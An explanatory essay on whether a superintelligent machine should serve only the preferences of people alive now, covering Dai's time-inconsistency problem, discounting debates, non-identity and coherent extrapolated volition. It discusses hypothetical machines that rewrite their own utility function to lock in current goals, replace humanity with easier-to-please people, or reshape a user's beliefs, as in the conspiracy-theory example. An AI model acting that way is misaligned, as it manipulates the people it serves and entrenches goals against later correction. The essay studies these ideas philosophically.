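# Whether the future of the universe should be shaped only by the preferences of people alive now

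## How the question arises

People often make decisions whose effects outlast them, such as draining wetlands, writing constitutions, burying nuclear waste and running up public debt. Economists, political theorists and moral philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight such decisions should give to the wishes of later people, who cannot vote, bargain or complain. In the extreme case, a group, or a machine acting for one, fixes how the very long run turns out. The question is then whether only the preferences of people alive at that moment should count, or whether people not yet born should also count in their own right.

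A preference here is a ranking of ways the world could go. It may concern other people or times after one's own death, and it can be satisfied without the person feeling satisfied. If a woman prefers that her town still stand in 2200 and it does, her preference is satisfied, even though she will be dead. Present people are everyone alive when a decision is made, so the group changes with every birth and death. A person counts in her own right when the decision-maker weighs her preferences directly. She counts only indirectly when her preferences matter because she is cared about by someone whose preferences the decision-maker weighs.

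The question arose in its present form from a problem in preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that most satisfies people's preferences, added up over everybody. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) starts from a puzzle that a user called DanielLC posted in May 2007 on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe match, DanielLC asked, "wouldn’t it be much easier to change peoples’ preferences than the universe?"

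The philosopher Zinke works out the same puzzle in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. On her definition, a preference is satisfied if and only if what the person prefers is the case, whether or not the person knows about it or feels fulfilled. Satisfaction can therefore come from changing either the facts or the preference, and a theory that values only total satisfaction gives no reason to favour either method. Changing the preference sometimes looks right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may do better to interest her in painting than to pay for singing lessons. Without some limit, though, this method leads to what Zinke calls the preference adjustment machine. It deletes all the unsatisfied preferences of anyone plugged into it, then creates very strong preferences for whatever happens to be the case, down to the weekday on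 which the last dinosaur died. If everyone were plugged in, satisfaction would be at its maximum even though nothing outside people's heads had changed.

A commenter named Kutta made the obvious objection under Dai's post that people prefer to keep the preferences they have. Zinke's answer to this objection is that one could first alter the preference against tampering, and further tampering would then frustrate nobody's preferences. She still finds the machine objectionable and suspects that the reason is something like personal autonomy, but she sees no natural place for that value in a theory whose only good is satisfied preferences.

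### Dai's three rules

Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, published his post on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence, and he treated the puzzle as a problem of programming. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human being, and has to write its utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes and which it then acts to make as high as possible. The outcomes are whole histories of the world. Write uᵢ(w) for the score that person i gives to history w. Dai's first formula is

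U(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over everyone who exists at any time in w.

Under this all-persons rule, the machine's actions affect whose scores are counted. The machine might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to please, or it might persuade the living to be content with the universe as it is. Another commenter, Hal Finney, was not much troubled by the persuasion. He thought there were probably strong limits to how far people can be persuaded, and that there was a long tradition of advice to enjoy life as one finds it. Wei Dai replied that if such limits exist, the machine would physically modify people instead.

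In a small example, A and B live beside a forest, and a machine can keep the forest, clear it, or replace everyone with new people. A and B each score keeping the forest at 10, clearing it at 2 and replacement at 0. If the machine keeps or clears the forest, A and B will have three successors, C, D and E, who each grow up to score keeping it at 2 and clearing it at 9. If the machine replaces everyone, C, D and E never exist, and the ten newcomers each score replacement at 10. The example assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's. All of Dai's formulas need some such assumption because they add scores across people.

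Under the all-persons rule, keeping the forest scores 2 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 26, and clearing it scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 9 = 31. Replacing everyone scores 0 from A and B, who still count because they did exist, and 100 from the newcomers, so the machine chooses replacement. Four newcomers would have been enough, since 40 beats 31. Whether keeping the forest beats clearing it also depends on the number of people. With two successors instead of three, keeping it would have won by 24 to 22. The machine controls both how many people there will be and what they will like, and it can raise the total by changing either.

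Dai's second formula shuts newcomers out:

U′(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over everyone who exists at the time of decision.

Under the moving base, the machine counts only the preferences of people who exist when it decides. Those people are A and B, so keeping the forest scores 20, clearing it scores 4 and replacement scores 0. The machine therefore keeps the forest. Creating contented people no longer raises the score. Neither does persuading A and B to love bare ground, because the machine judges that plan by their current preferences, by which bare ground is worth 4.

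The problem arises after A and B die. The people who exist at the time of decision are then C, D and E, and the same machine, using the same formula, scores keeping the forest at 6 and clearing it at 27.

| | Keep the forest | Clear it | Replace everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-persons rule (U) | 26 | 31 | 100 |
| Moving base (U′) while only A and B live | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Moving base (U′) once A and B are dead | 6 | 27 | not offered |
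| Fixed base (U″) set while only A and B live | 20 | 4 | 0 |

This is time inconsistency, which means ranking two options one way in advance and the other way when the time comes, though nothing new has been learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Choice* describes a familiar case. A person wants to save for a decent retirement, but whenever a chance to save comes close she prefers one more trivial indulgence, and she ends up with a life she had planned to avoid. Her ranking flips because she discounts what is distant. In the forest example, the ranking flips because the list of people has changed, even though nobody's tastes have.

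### Why the machine would rewrite itself

A person has limited means of binding her later self. A machine that can edit its own program has better ones. Consider what it would calculate while A and B are its only constituents. If it leaves its formula alone, it can foresee that it will one day serve C, D and E and will then clear the forest. The history that results is "clear it", which A and B together score at 4. Alternatively it can edit the formula today, so that the words "at the time of decision" give way to a date, T0, the moment of the edit:

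U″(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over everyone who existed at T0.

With this fixed base the forest is kept permanently, and A and B score that history at 20. Under the machine's current formula, 20 is higher than 4, so it makes the edit. If the generations overlap, it also has reason to hurry. Once C, D and E are all born and all five people are alive, the totals are 26 for keeping the forest and 31 for clearing it, so the ranking flips and an edit in favour of A and B alone would count as a loss.

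*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the general test: a rational machine should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off as measured by the function it already has. A change usually fails this test, because a future self with other goals will serve the present ones badly. The exceptions require a special circumstance, such as other agents treating the machine better afterwards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves similarly that an agent that anticipates the effects of editing itself and judges the future by its current utility function will essentially leave its goals alone, even if it could make any edit at any time.

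Dai's machine satisfies both of those conditions but still rewrites itself. Its formula refers to the time of decision, so the goal changes over time if the text stays the same. The machine therefore edits the formula for the same reason an ordinary agent leaves its goals alone: to keep its current goal from changing.

Mitchell Porter, in the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, objected that only a badly programmed machine would behave like this. He argued that once a utility function depends on time, "current utility function" can mean either the function that changes from date to date or today's version of it held constant, and a machine meant to follow the first should not replace it with the second. He is right that a designer could build a machine that lets its ranking change with the generations and never edits itself. But such a machine would let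 A and B end up with a history they score at 4 when it could have secured them 20. It would no longer be maximising the total preferences of the people who exist when it decides, and its designer would need a further principle to justify building it that way.

A proposal from Stuart Armstrong in the same thread ran into the same difficulty. He suggested that the machine judge each decision by people's present preferences and ignore how the decision would change those preferences. For example, it would decide whether to industrialise a tribe by what the tribe wants now, and if it went ahead, it would then serve the wishes of the industrialised tribe. Justin Shovelain asked what would stop the machine from immediately changing itself to care only about people's present wishes. Armstrong acknowledged that the idea did not work as it stood.

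### What is wrong with a fixed base

The fixed base avoids the faults that Dai had found in the other two formulas. A machine that runs on it gains nothing by manufacturing easily pleased people, and it does not reverse its decisions as the population turns over. But Dai worried that the whole future would be shaped by the preferences of "those who happen to be alive at some arbitrary point in ...". T0 is arbitrary because, if somebody had switched the machine on a generation later, it would have cleared the forest for ever on behalf of C, D and E. He presumed that people drawn to utilitarianism would not want this version of it.

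Two reviews of an older debate lend that presumption some support. Rabinowicz and Österberg asked in 1996 whether a preference utilitarian should locate value in the satisfaction of preferences or in the things people prefer. Rabinowicz chose the things preferred. On his view, if we now want rain forests to survive even in a hypothetical case where nobody would care about them, their survival would be valuable in that case, although it would satisfy no one. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) objected that this is not a form of utilitarianism, because it makes value independent of how well anybody fares. van Roojen (1996) added that such a view can recommend anti-utilitarian choices, since it makes the value of a situation depend on wishes that the people in it do not have.

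The fixed base has a similar result, but at later dates rather than in hypothetical cases. It protects the forest even when everyone then alive would rather clear it. The parallel is imperfect because A and B did exist, and a forest that outlives them satisfies their preference, whereas the forest in Rabinowicz's example satisfies nobody's. A defender of the fixed base can therefore say that it still serves people, though they are dead, but has yet to explain why it should serve only them.

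The question of which preferences count also arises within a single life, where it can be considered apart from questions about the unborn. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but would give her more satisfaction over her lifetime. Whether the pill is good for her depends on whether we judge it by the preferences she has before taking it or add up her satisfaction before and after.

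*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example of this kind, in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob at first wants never to see them, but exposure would turn him into a believer who always wants more. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, the first exposure scores −100 points and each later one scores 100, so over any run of more than two steps the best policy is to convert him. If the system scores every moment by his initial preferences, it never shows him conspiracy theories. But if Bob starts out as a believer, it shows them to him for as long as it runs, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve and found that every one either encouraged unwanted influence or was too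 cautious to be of practical use. Bob's earlier and later selves are related roughly as A and B are to C, D and E, so scoring by his preferences at each moment has the weakness of the all-persons rule, while scoring by his initial preferences has that of the fixed base.

### Whose preferences, and about whom

Dai's question is whose preferences go into the sum, which is easy to confuse with whom those preferences are about. The fixed base counts only the preferences of people alive at T0, but it does not limit what they may care about. A might score the forest at 10 because she likes to walk in it, or because she wants C, D and E to be able to. Either way, the machine records 10 from A and does not count what C thinks of forests. If A and B had wanted their successors to have whatever those successors turned out to want, they might each have scored clearing at 9 and keeping at 2. Under the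 fixed base, the machine would then have cleared the forest by 18 to 4, still without consulting C, D or E.

Counting only present people's preferences therefore does not mean that only present people matter. In the first reply to Dai's post, a commenter called wedrifid relied on this distinction by pointing to the altruistic preferences of people now alive. Wedrifid also questioned what "should" could mean in such a case. Conversely, the all-persons rule gives full weight to future people who care only about themselves.

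Dai was testing preference utilitarianism. "I’m not a utilitarian myself", he told wedrifid, but he had some intellectual sympathy with the view and wanted to see it in its most coherent form. He pointed to one possible solution, the economist Robin Hanson's idea of weighing the preferences of past, future and even merely possible people, but he did not think Hanson had worked out the weights. Equal weights will not work because for every logically possible utility function there is another with the opposite ranking, as a commenter named RobinZ noted, and the two cancel out.

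The dilemma has changed little since Dai wrote about it. In an essay on why preference utilitarianism fails to convince, niplav (2023) argues that counting only existing preferences obliges one to stabilise them, which leaves no room for moral growth. Counting the preferences of possible people, niplav argues, leads to breeding as many people as possible who strongly want to have been born, whether or not they enjoy being alive.

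People have answered Dai's question in three ways. Some think that people alive now should decide, and that future people should have only as much influence as people alive now care to give them. Others think future people's preferences should count directly, alongside those of people alive now. A third group thinks each generation should decide in its turn, rather than one generation deciding for all the rest.

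## The case for letting people alive now decide

Several people who replied to Dai's post saw nothing wrong with the fixed base, arguing from what it means to act on a preference. Economists in the 1950s and 1960s had already reached a similar view of public investment by arguing from democracy. In 1992 the philosopher David Heyd came close to the same position, starting from the fact that our decisions help determine who will exist. The three arguments are independent, and they do not all support the same rule.

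### The argument from agency

Dai had asked whether a machine that fixes its formula at T0 reaches the right outcome. A commenter called jimmy, replying to *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, thought that it did. jimmy wanted the machine to serve only jimmy's own preferences. If the machine's builder cares about other people, the builder's preferences already give those people some weight, and any further weight is by definition more than the builder wants them to have. wedrifid offered the same idea as a complete moral philosophy, in which the universe should satisfy wedrifid's preferences as fully as possible, and altruism and cooperation matter only as far as they follow from that.

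Kutta applied this reasoning to people in general. Kutta thought that people alive now already care deeply about future people, so a designer need not add future people's preferences to the formula separately. The preferences of people alive now already cover everything that ought to be in the formula, at least if the machine works from what people would want on fuller reflection (an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition). Adding something that present people do not care about, even on reflection, seemed to Kutta as arbitrary as adopting the goals of a random machine that wants paperclips.

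The forest example shows what Kutta was worried about. Suppose that A scores clearing the forest at 2, with 1 for her own use of the open land and 1 because she knows C will like it. If the machine also adds C's own score of 9, C's liking for open land is counted twice, once at the strength A gives it and once at full strength. A never asked for the second count. But the fixed base also adds B's scores to A's, so if A cares about B, B's wishes are counted twice too. Kutta's reasoning is therefore as much a case against adding up the preferences of everyone alive now as against including the unborn.

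A commenter called amcknight objected that replacing "my" with the name in wedrifid's philosophy turns it into the claim that the universe should satisfy wedrifid's preferences. That wedrifid happens to be wedrifid did not seem to amcknight a good enough reason to favor those preferences over amcknight's own. Another commenter, pedanterrific, asked why a moral philosophy should not be arbitrary, and amcknight compared that attitude to keeping one's religion after learning about all the others.

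Both sides have a point, because wedrifid's sentence can be read in two ways. If wedrifid is stating an aim, wedrifid does not have to justify it to amcknight, who will aim at something else. If wedrifid is claiming that something ought to happen, amcknight needs a reason to accept the claim. "Because these preferences are mine" is a reason that everyone can give, including people who will live in 2200. Dai had asked whether the outcome was right, and stating one's aims does not answer that.

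The premise that people act only on preferences they have is also compatible with wanting the machine to weigh the preferences of everyone who will ever live. A person who installs the all-persons rule because she wants this is acting on a preference of her own. To show that her choice is a mistake, or that nobody else need join her, jimmy and Kutta would have to add that people have reason to do only what serves their existing preferences. Bernard Williams defended a claim of this kind in 1979, and philosophers still disagree about it. Someone who rejects it can say that A has a reason to consider C whether or not A cares. The defender's best reply is that if A does not care, and reflection would not make her care, it is hard to see how that reason could ever lead her to act.

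The step from "I" to "everyone alive now" also needs a justification. In the comments on Dai's post, Hanson asked why the machine should consider anyone except its builders, beyond the extent to which the builders care about others. He meant this as a warning that a designer who ignores merely possible creatures may go on to ignore future ones, then animals, then people with low IQs or the wrong values, until only the designer's friends are left.

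jimmy's way of closing the gap was cooperation. Builders who promise to serve other people's preferences get more help and are more likely to succeed, so the right group to average over is the group they can easily trade with. People alive at the time are the easiest to trade with, although jimmy thought that there were ways of trading even with the dead. Hanson's own moral theory, which he called "dealism", works similarly. Creatures get weight in a deal because they have something to offer, or because somebody who has something to offer cares about them. Another commenter, mattnewport, observed that chickens have little to offer him but their flesh, and that weighting by what people can offer or threaten looked more like might-is-right than like utilitarianism. A commenter called denisbider pointed out that once the machine rules everything, nobody has anything to offer it, and concluded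 that all creatures, past, present and potential, should then count equally. Dai answered that a programmer who thought like Hanson would set the weights beforehand, according to how much each person had helped to create the machine.

If Dai was right about that, the agency argument favours the builders and whoever they need or care about. A subsistence farmer alive today may have as little to trade with the builders as someone born in 2200. The argument extends to everyone alive now only if the builders want to include them all or cannot succeed without them.

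A commenter called Nanani argued that we can only guess what unborn people prefer, so the machine should give more weight to the preferences it can actually learn. Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher whose work shaped much of the later debate about future people, discussed a similar argument about public policy in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983). He agreed that we should give less weight to predictions that are more likely to be false. But predictions do not become less reliable at a steady rate as they reach further ahead, and some predictions about the distant future are safer than others about next year. It is hard to guess whether people in 2400 will like forests, but easy to predict that they will not want radiation sickness. Our ignorance therefore justifies discounting particular guesses about what later people will want, but not ignoring the wishes we can predict.

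### The argument from democracy

Economists faced this question when choosing a social discount rate, the percentage by which a government marks down costs and benefits for each year they lie in the future. From 1972, the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to use a rate of 10 percent. Robinson (1990) calculates in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that, at this rate, a benefit a century away is worth less than one ten-thousandth of the same benefit today.

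Earlier economists had mostly regarded people's impatience as a fault for governments to correct. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), attributed it to defective reasoning and described the government as "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". During the 1930s and 1940s, however, mainstream economists in Britain and America began to measure welfare by how far people get what they want instead of by their objective needs. They then treated impatience as another preference that policy should respect.

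In 1957, Otto Eckstein held that consumer sovereignty, the principle that policy should follow what individuals themselves prefer, was the foundation of all government policy that affects future generations. Joe Bain took a similar position in 1960. Stephen Marglin went furthest in 1963, rejecting Pigou's view as "authoritarian" and arguing that a democratic government should "reflect only the preferences of present individuals". The argument is that a government gets its authority from its citizens, who are people alive now. If officials invest more for the year 2100 than the citizens want, they are spending the citizens' money on a purpose the citizens have refused, and they cannot claim that the people of 2100 authorised it.

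Eckstein and Marglin believed that people have one set of preferences for private spending and another for collective decisions, and would choose a lower discount rate for public projects than for their own purchases. They therefore did not think that interest rates show what citizens want for posterity. Someone who would never pay alone for a sea wall to protect strangers in 2150 may vote for a tax that makes everybody pay for it. The two economists proposed setting the rate from a mixture of market prices and political decisions. Marglin's rule therefore allows heavy spending on later generations, as long as present citizens want it.

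Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, replied that the argument confuses two questions. The first is whether a community is morally justified in caring less about the remote effects of its policies. The second is whether, if most of its members believe that it is, their government should overrule them. A belief in democracy helps to answer the second question but is irrelevant to the first. In the longer version of the paper, Parfit imagines a majority that wants to wage an aggressive war and cares nothing about the slaughter of innocent foreigners. Their vote might settle what the government does without showing that they were right not to care.

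The distinction matters for Dai's question. If all of humanity were about to vote on what formula to give the machine, a conscientious voter might want to know whether the formula should include the unborn. Telling her that the machine should do what the voters want would not help, because she is a voter trying to decide what to want.

Opponents of Marglin also object that future people have no vote. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that the absence of the injured parties makes a public decision about saving all the more open to question. He added that a democrat can resist such a decision by civil disobedience or conscientious refusal and still be a democrat, unless she thinks another form of government would be better. Tyler Cowen and Parfit returned to the argument in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), where they also noted that the people most affected by these policies have no vote on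 them. In *Representing future generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes democracies as prone by nature to this problem, which he calls "presentism", a bias in the laws in favour of present over future generations.

A defender of Marglin can answer that democracies give votes to their members, not to everyone their decisions affect. Danish energy policy affects Swedes, who do not vote in Danish elections, and few people think this makes Denmark undemocratic. But Swedes have a government that can protest, bargain and retaliate, whereas the people of 2200 have none. Their exclusion may be unavoidable, and it does not make the vote illegitimate, but it does make the result poor evidence that the policy treats them fairly.

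The charge of authoritarianism rests partly on a more general belief that governments should let people run their own lives. As Robinson points out, that belief does not apply to decisions that mostly affect other people. John Broome (1978) argued that it does not even apply to every decision about people's own affairs. Liberals value the process by which individuals make their own choices, but this does not mean that a government that has to choose for them must choose what they would have chosen.

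Some economists have relied on present preferences for a more practical reason, which is that the alternative seems to demand too much. In 1928 Frank Ramsey calculated how much a society should save to maximize total utility over all generations, counted equally. Since there is no end to the people who would benefit from present saving, the answer was, in his words, "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Discounting future utility at a rate based on people's actual impatience reduces the demand to a tolerable level. Parfit argued that this misdescribes what people believe, which is that no generation has to make more than certain kinds of sacrifice for later ones. Such a limit protects people alive now without treating later people as unimportant. A discount rate, by contrast, may imply that we should prevent a minor catastrophe soon instead of a major one much later,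 even if preventing the major one would require no greater sacrifice.

Marglin's claim still holds as a limit on officials. Being convinced that posterity deserves more does not give a minister or a programmer the authority to impose that view on citizens who disagree. She has to persuade them. This limit is especially important for whoever builds Dai's machine, since no later election could remove the machine. Claiming to represent the unborn does not solve the problem, because the unborn did not appoint her and cannot dismiss her. The limit may have exceptions. Many democrats would think that an official should refuse to carry out a majority's policy if it would gravely harm people outside the electorate, as in Parfit's war.

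### The argument from dependence

So far the successors in the forest example have been the same people whether the machine keeps the forest or clears it, but large decisions usually change who is born. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. A policy that changes where people live and work also changes whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, probably nobody then alive would have existed if the policy had been different.

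Suppose that clearing the forest brings a road and a sawmill, and that the next generation consists of F, G and H instead of C, D and E. The soil washes away, and F, G and H live to 60, whereas C, D and E would have lived to 80. F, G and H are still glad to be alive. F cannot complain that clearing the forest made her worse off, because she would never have existed if the machine had kept it. C would have lived longer than F, but C does not exist and so cannot complain either. The decision seems to have been bad for the future, yet it is hard to name a person for whom it was worse. Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and regarded it as a puzzle that a good moral theory would have to solve.

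In *Genethics* (1992), Heyd argues that all value is value for somebody, so a person's interests can guide a choice only if that person exists or will exist whichever way the choice goes. He accepts that when a choice determines whether there will be people, how many, or which ones, only the interests and ideals of those who meet this condition count. They can include people not yet born. A child who will be born next month whatever we do today has a claim on where we bury our waste. But hardly anyone in the distant future will meet the condition, so a group deciding how the very long run turns out would have almost nobody to consider except itself and its contemporaries.

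Heyd's principle also explains where the all-persons rule went wrong when it favoured replacing everyone. If people whose existence depends on a choice have no claim on that choice, the newcomers' points don't count, and A and B have no reason to favour the plan.

Almost everybody thinks that if we could create a child whose life would contain nothing but pain, her suffering would be a reason not to, for her own sake and whatever her parents want. Heyd's principle, however, gives her no claim, because her existence depends on the choice. Heyd accepts this and denies that a person can be the victim of her own creation. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has to admit that a person can count in the decision that produces her, and must then explain why a bad life should count against creating someone if a good life does not count in favour.

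One response, which Parfit favored for most of his career, is to stop looking for a victim. In 2011 he wrote that since we cannot appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist, we should appeal to the impartial reasons of people who do. A future in which people live to 80 is better than one in which other people live to 60, and anybody alive now has a reason to prefer it. Heyd would reject this because it counts an outcome as better although it is better for nobody. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected, also excludes such appeals. Scanlon allows people to reject a principle for what it does to individuals, but not because the world would be better on the whole without it. A person who accepts Parfit's impartial reasons gives weight to how well later people live, but does not thereby give independent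 weight to their preferences.

Other philosophers have tried to show that the people concerned do have complaints. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) examine several such attempts in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, while criticising Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist who argues that we can wrong only people who did, do or will actually exist. Her restriction is looser than Heyd's. It excludes C, who never exists, but not F, G and H, who will exist, even though their existence depends on the decision. But clearing the forest did not make F worse off, so she would need some other ground for complaint.

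Rahul Kumar answers that one can wrong people without making them worse off. A driver who speeds through a crossing wrongs the pedestrians even if, by luck, she hits nobody, because she ignored their interests. Similarly, the people who cleared the forest may have ignored the interests of whoever would live on the land afterwards, and F is one of those people. Finneron-Burns agrees that one can wrong somebody without harming her if one ignores the interests of a standpoint, which is a set of characteristics and interests that a person could have. But she denies that a standpoint can include an interest in existing. So Kumar's answer may give F a complaint about thin soil, but it gives C no complaint about never having lived.

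On a bolder view, C has a complaint too. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, and separately Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, have defended the view that never existing has the same value for a person as a life that is neither good nor bad. If so, C's good life would have been better for her than never existing, and clearing the forest deprived her of it. Finneron-Burns objects that every action prevents some possible people from existing, so if they could all complain, "even basic, everyday activities would be morally wrong". Her objection is strong if any single complaint is enough to rule out an action, as it nearly is in Scanlon's theory, but much weaker if complaints are weighted and added up, as in Dai's formulas.

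In his last paper, published after his death, Parfit tried an intermediate position that Krister Bykvist had proposed earlier, that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than not existing. Parfit proposed a "Wide Person-Affecting Principle", under which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people are different. Eighty good years would benefit C more than 60 benefit F, so clearing the forest is in one way worse, and nobody has to compare F's life with F's never having lived. Beard and Kaczmarek go further and argue that we can wrong someone by failing to create her if she would have had a good life. They acknowledge that Parfit never settled this. He promised to return to the idea that an act without a victim cannot be wrong, but he did not do so.

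Parfit's principle works well when the two outcomes contain the same number of people. When the numbers differ, applying it by adding up benefits makes the plan to replace everyone attractive again, because ten newcomers with good lives receive more benefit in total than C, D and E. Heyd's principle avoids that result, but only by treating the child in constant pain as having no claim. The replies show that people whose existence depends on a choice do not obviously lose their claim on it. But none of the replies supplies agreed weights for such claims, which Dai also found missing from Hanson's proposal.

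### Which rule each argument supports

The argument from agency supports a fixed base. If A and B can make the result they prefer permanent, they have every reason to do so, just as Dai's machine has reason to edit its formula. But the argument doesn't show that they should include everyone alive at T0, or that later people must accept their authority. If C ever gains control of the machine, she will have the same reason to reset it to her own preferences.

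The argument from democracy supports counting only the preferences of whoever is a citizen at the time. Marglin gave authority to the present members of the political community, and in 2100 those members will be different people. If a machine were still enforcing the wishes of the voters of 2026, the citizens of 2100 would have a government that followed the preferences of the dead and ignored theirs. Anyone who accepts Marglin's principle as a general principle of democracy has to regard that as undemocratic, even though the principle allows present citizens to decline to provide for later ones.

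Heyd's argument also leads to a moving base. While A and B are choosing, C has no claim, because her existence depends on their choice. Once she is alive, later decisions about the forest cannot affect whether she exists, so whoever makes them must consider her along with everyone else. If the machine decides afresh in each generation, it therefore has to count C once she is alive. A and B could avoid this by building a machine that never reconsiders, and C would have no claim against their having built it. But Heyd's principle gives them no reason to build it. Their reason would have to be their own wish to see the forest outlast them, which is the argument from agency again.

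## Basing the future on the extrapolated wishes of existing humans

Kutta defended the fixed base, provided the machine worked from what present people would want on fuller reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had published such a plan six years before Dai's post. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes what a superintelligent machine should do first if its builders could give it any goal. The machine would work out the extrapolated preferences of everyone alive, meaning what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer and understood themselves better. It would then act where those preferences agree.

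Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A. In a second example, Fred is wrong about more than one fact. He decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. Suppose a machine that can read his mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count Steve's death as something Fred wants. Because people grow up among others, he would also have the machine model how they influence one another as they learn.

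The word "coherent" refers to agreement between different people's extrapolated preferences. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an explanatory website, gives an example. On reflection, almost everyone might object to being turned into paperclips by a badly designed machine but still disagree about pizza toppings. Yudkowsky's machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. The strength of a preference also matters, so a firm wish held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Dai's fixed base, by contrast, adds up scores and acts on the total. If reflection left A devoted to the forest and made B equally determined to clear it, Yudkowsky's machine would leave the decision to people.

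Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point. The extrapolated population could rewrite the program, give chimpanzees a say, or switch the machine off. The group whose wishes are extrapolated is therefore fixed only at the first step, and later people can join it if present people, on reflection, would let them. But present people could shut later people out of some decisions. Yudkowsky guessed that the machine's successor would contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later".

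He acknowledged that the future might hold octillions of lives, which would seem to outweigh the six billion people then alive. But he argued that those six billion "carry the seed complexity", meaning that later minds and their values will develop out of present ones. He concluded that at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to present people, although future generations may rethink them. Present people will clearly influence later values, but it does not follow that they are entitled to settle what happens, any more than grandparents are entitled to settle their grandchildren's affairs because the grandchildren take after them.

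### The ancient Greeks

Suppose the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent machine and given it their own values. Yudkowsky guesses on Arbital that they would have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. He asks what they could have done instead to avoid ruining the future for everyone after them. Telling the machine to do what is right would not have helped unless they could specify a question for it to compute. Letting its values drift would not have helped either, because a change need not be an improvement. They also could not have asked it what people would think a thousand years later, because the machine's own actions would affect the answer, and because people might by then have accidentally drugged themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their brains.

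Yudkowsky's solution is to specify which changes count as improvements: learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding oneself better. If an ancient Greek would stop caring about glorious death after such changes, the machine should not pursue it for him.

The example is a strong argument against a fixed base that uses people's preferences as they stand. If A and B want the forest kept only because they think spirits live in the trees, Dai's machine would keep it forever because of a mistake that C does not share. Extrapolation would correct that mistake. It would do less for C if she likes open land and A likes trees, because neither is wrong about anything, and A could learn every fact without coming to share C's taste. C would then get her way only if A, on reflection, wanted to defer to her.

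The example also does little to settle whose preferences the machine should extrapolate. If reflection would lead everyone to much the same conclusions, it hardly matters whether the machine starts from the Greeks, all living humans or its builders. Otherwise, the people left out have a reason to complain. Yudkowsky allows that the starting point may matter. He accepts that there may be several acceptable end points and that small choices by the programmers could decide between them, and he is content with this as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

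### Why start with people alive now

Yudkowsky gives three reasons on Arbital for leaving other mammals out of the group whose wishes are extrapolated. We might be wrong to think that they should have a say, and including them from the start could make the error permanent. Leaving them out is safer, because the machine will include them if humans would favour that on reflection. Other mammals might also have very strange extrapolated wishes, and might outvote the humans and choose a world in which they rule as emperors over other, suffering animals.

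The remaining reason is that, to avoid fighting over the machine, people need to agree on whose wishes it will extrapolate. Somebody who cares about animals can use her own share of influence to protect them. If she demands extra votes for the animals, a neighbour who does not care about them will object, and the programmers have no particular reason to side with her. Everyone alive now is an easy group to settle on. Game theorists call such a solution a Schelling point, meaning one that people would choose without discussing it.

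He gives similar reasons for leaving out intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. Many of them might have desires as foreign to us as a parasitic wasp's, humans could include them later, and they are not here to withdraw their support.

Yudkowsky finds it harder to justify excluding dead humans, because their wishes would not be especially alien and some of them contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. His argument for starting with the living rests on what people can agree to. The living are a simple group that includes everyone in the current political process, and the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for omitting him. If a large majority of the living would think it fair to include Szilard, the machine can do so.

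Yudkowsky includes small children and members of uncontacted tribes, even though they cannot rebuke anyone over a machine they have never heard of. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems to him more like being a "jerk" than ignoring powerless people who are dead. The children and tribe members will also be present in the future that the machine shapes, their relatives might take offence if it left them out, and including them keeps the rule for whom to count simple.

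These replies do not deal separately with people not yet born. Like the dead, the unborn cannot object. Their wishes might be alien if they live a million years from now, but probably not if they are born next year. They too will live in the future that the machine shapes, and a child born the day after the cut-off will live in it for longer than most of the people whose wishes determined it. If being there later is a reason to include a member of an uncontacted tribe, it is also a reason to include the child.

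A defender could reply, following Heyd, that the machine's actions help determine who is born but not whether the tribe exists. But even Heyd accepts that a child whose birth is already certain has a claim.

### Whether only the builders should count

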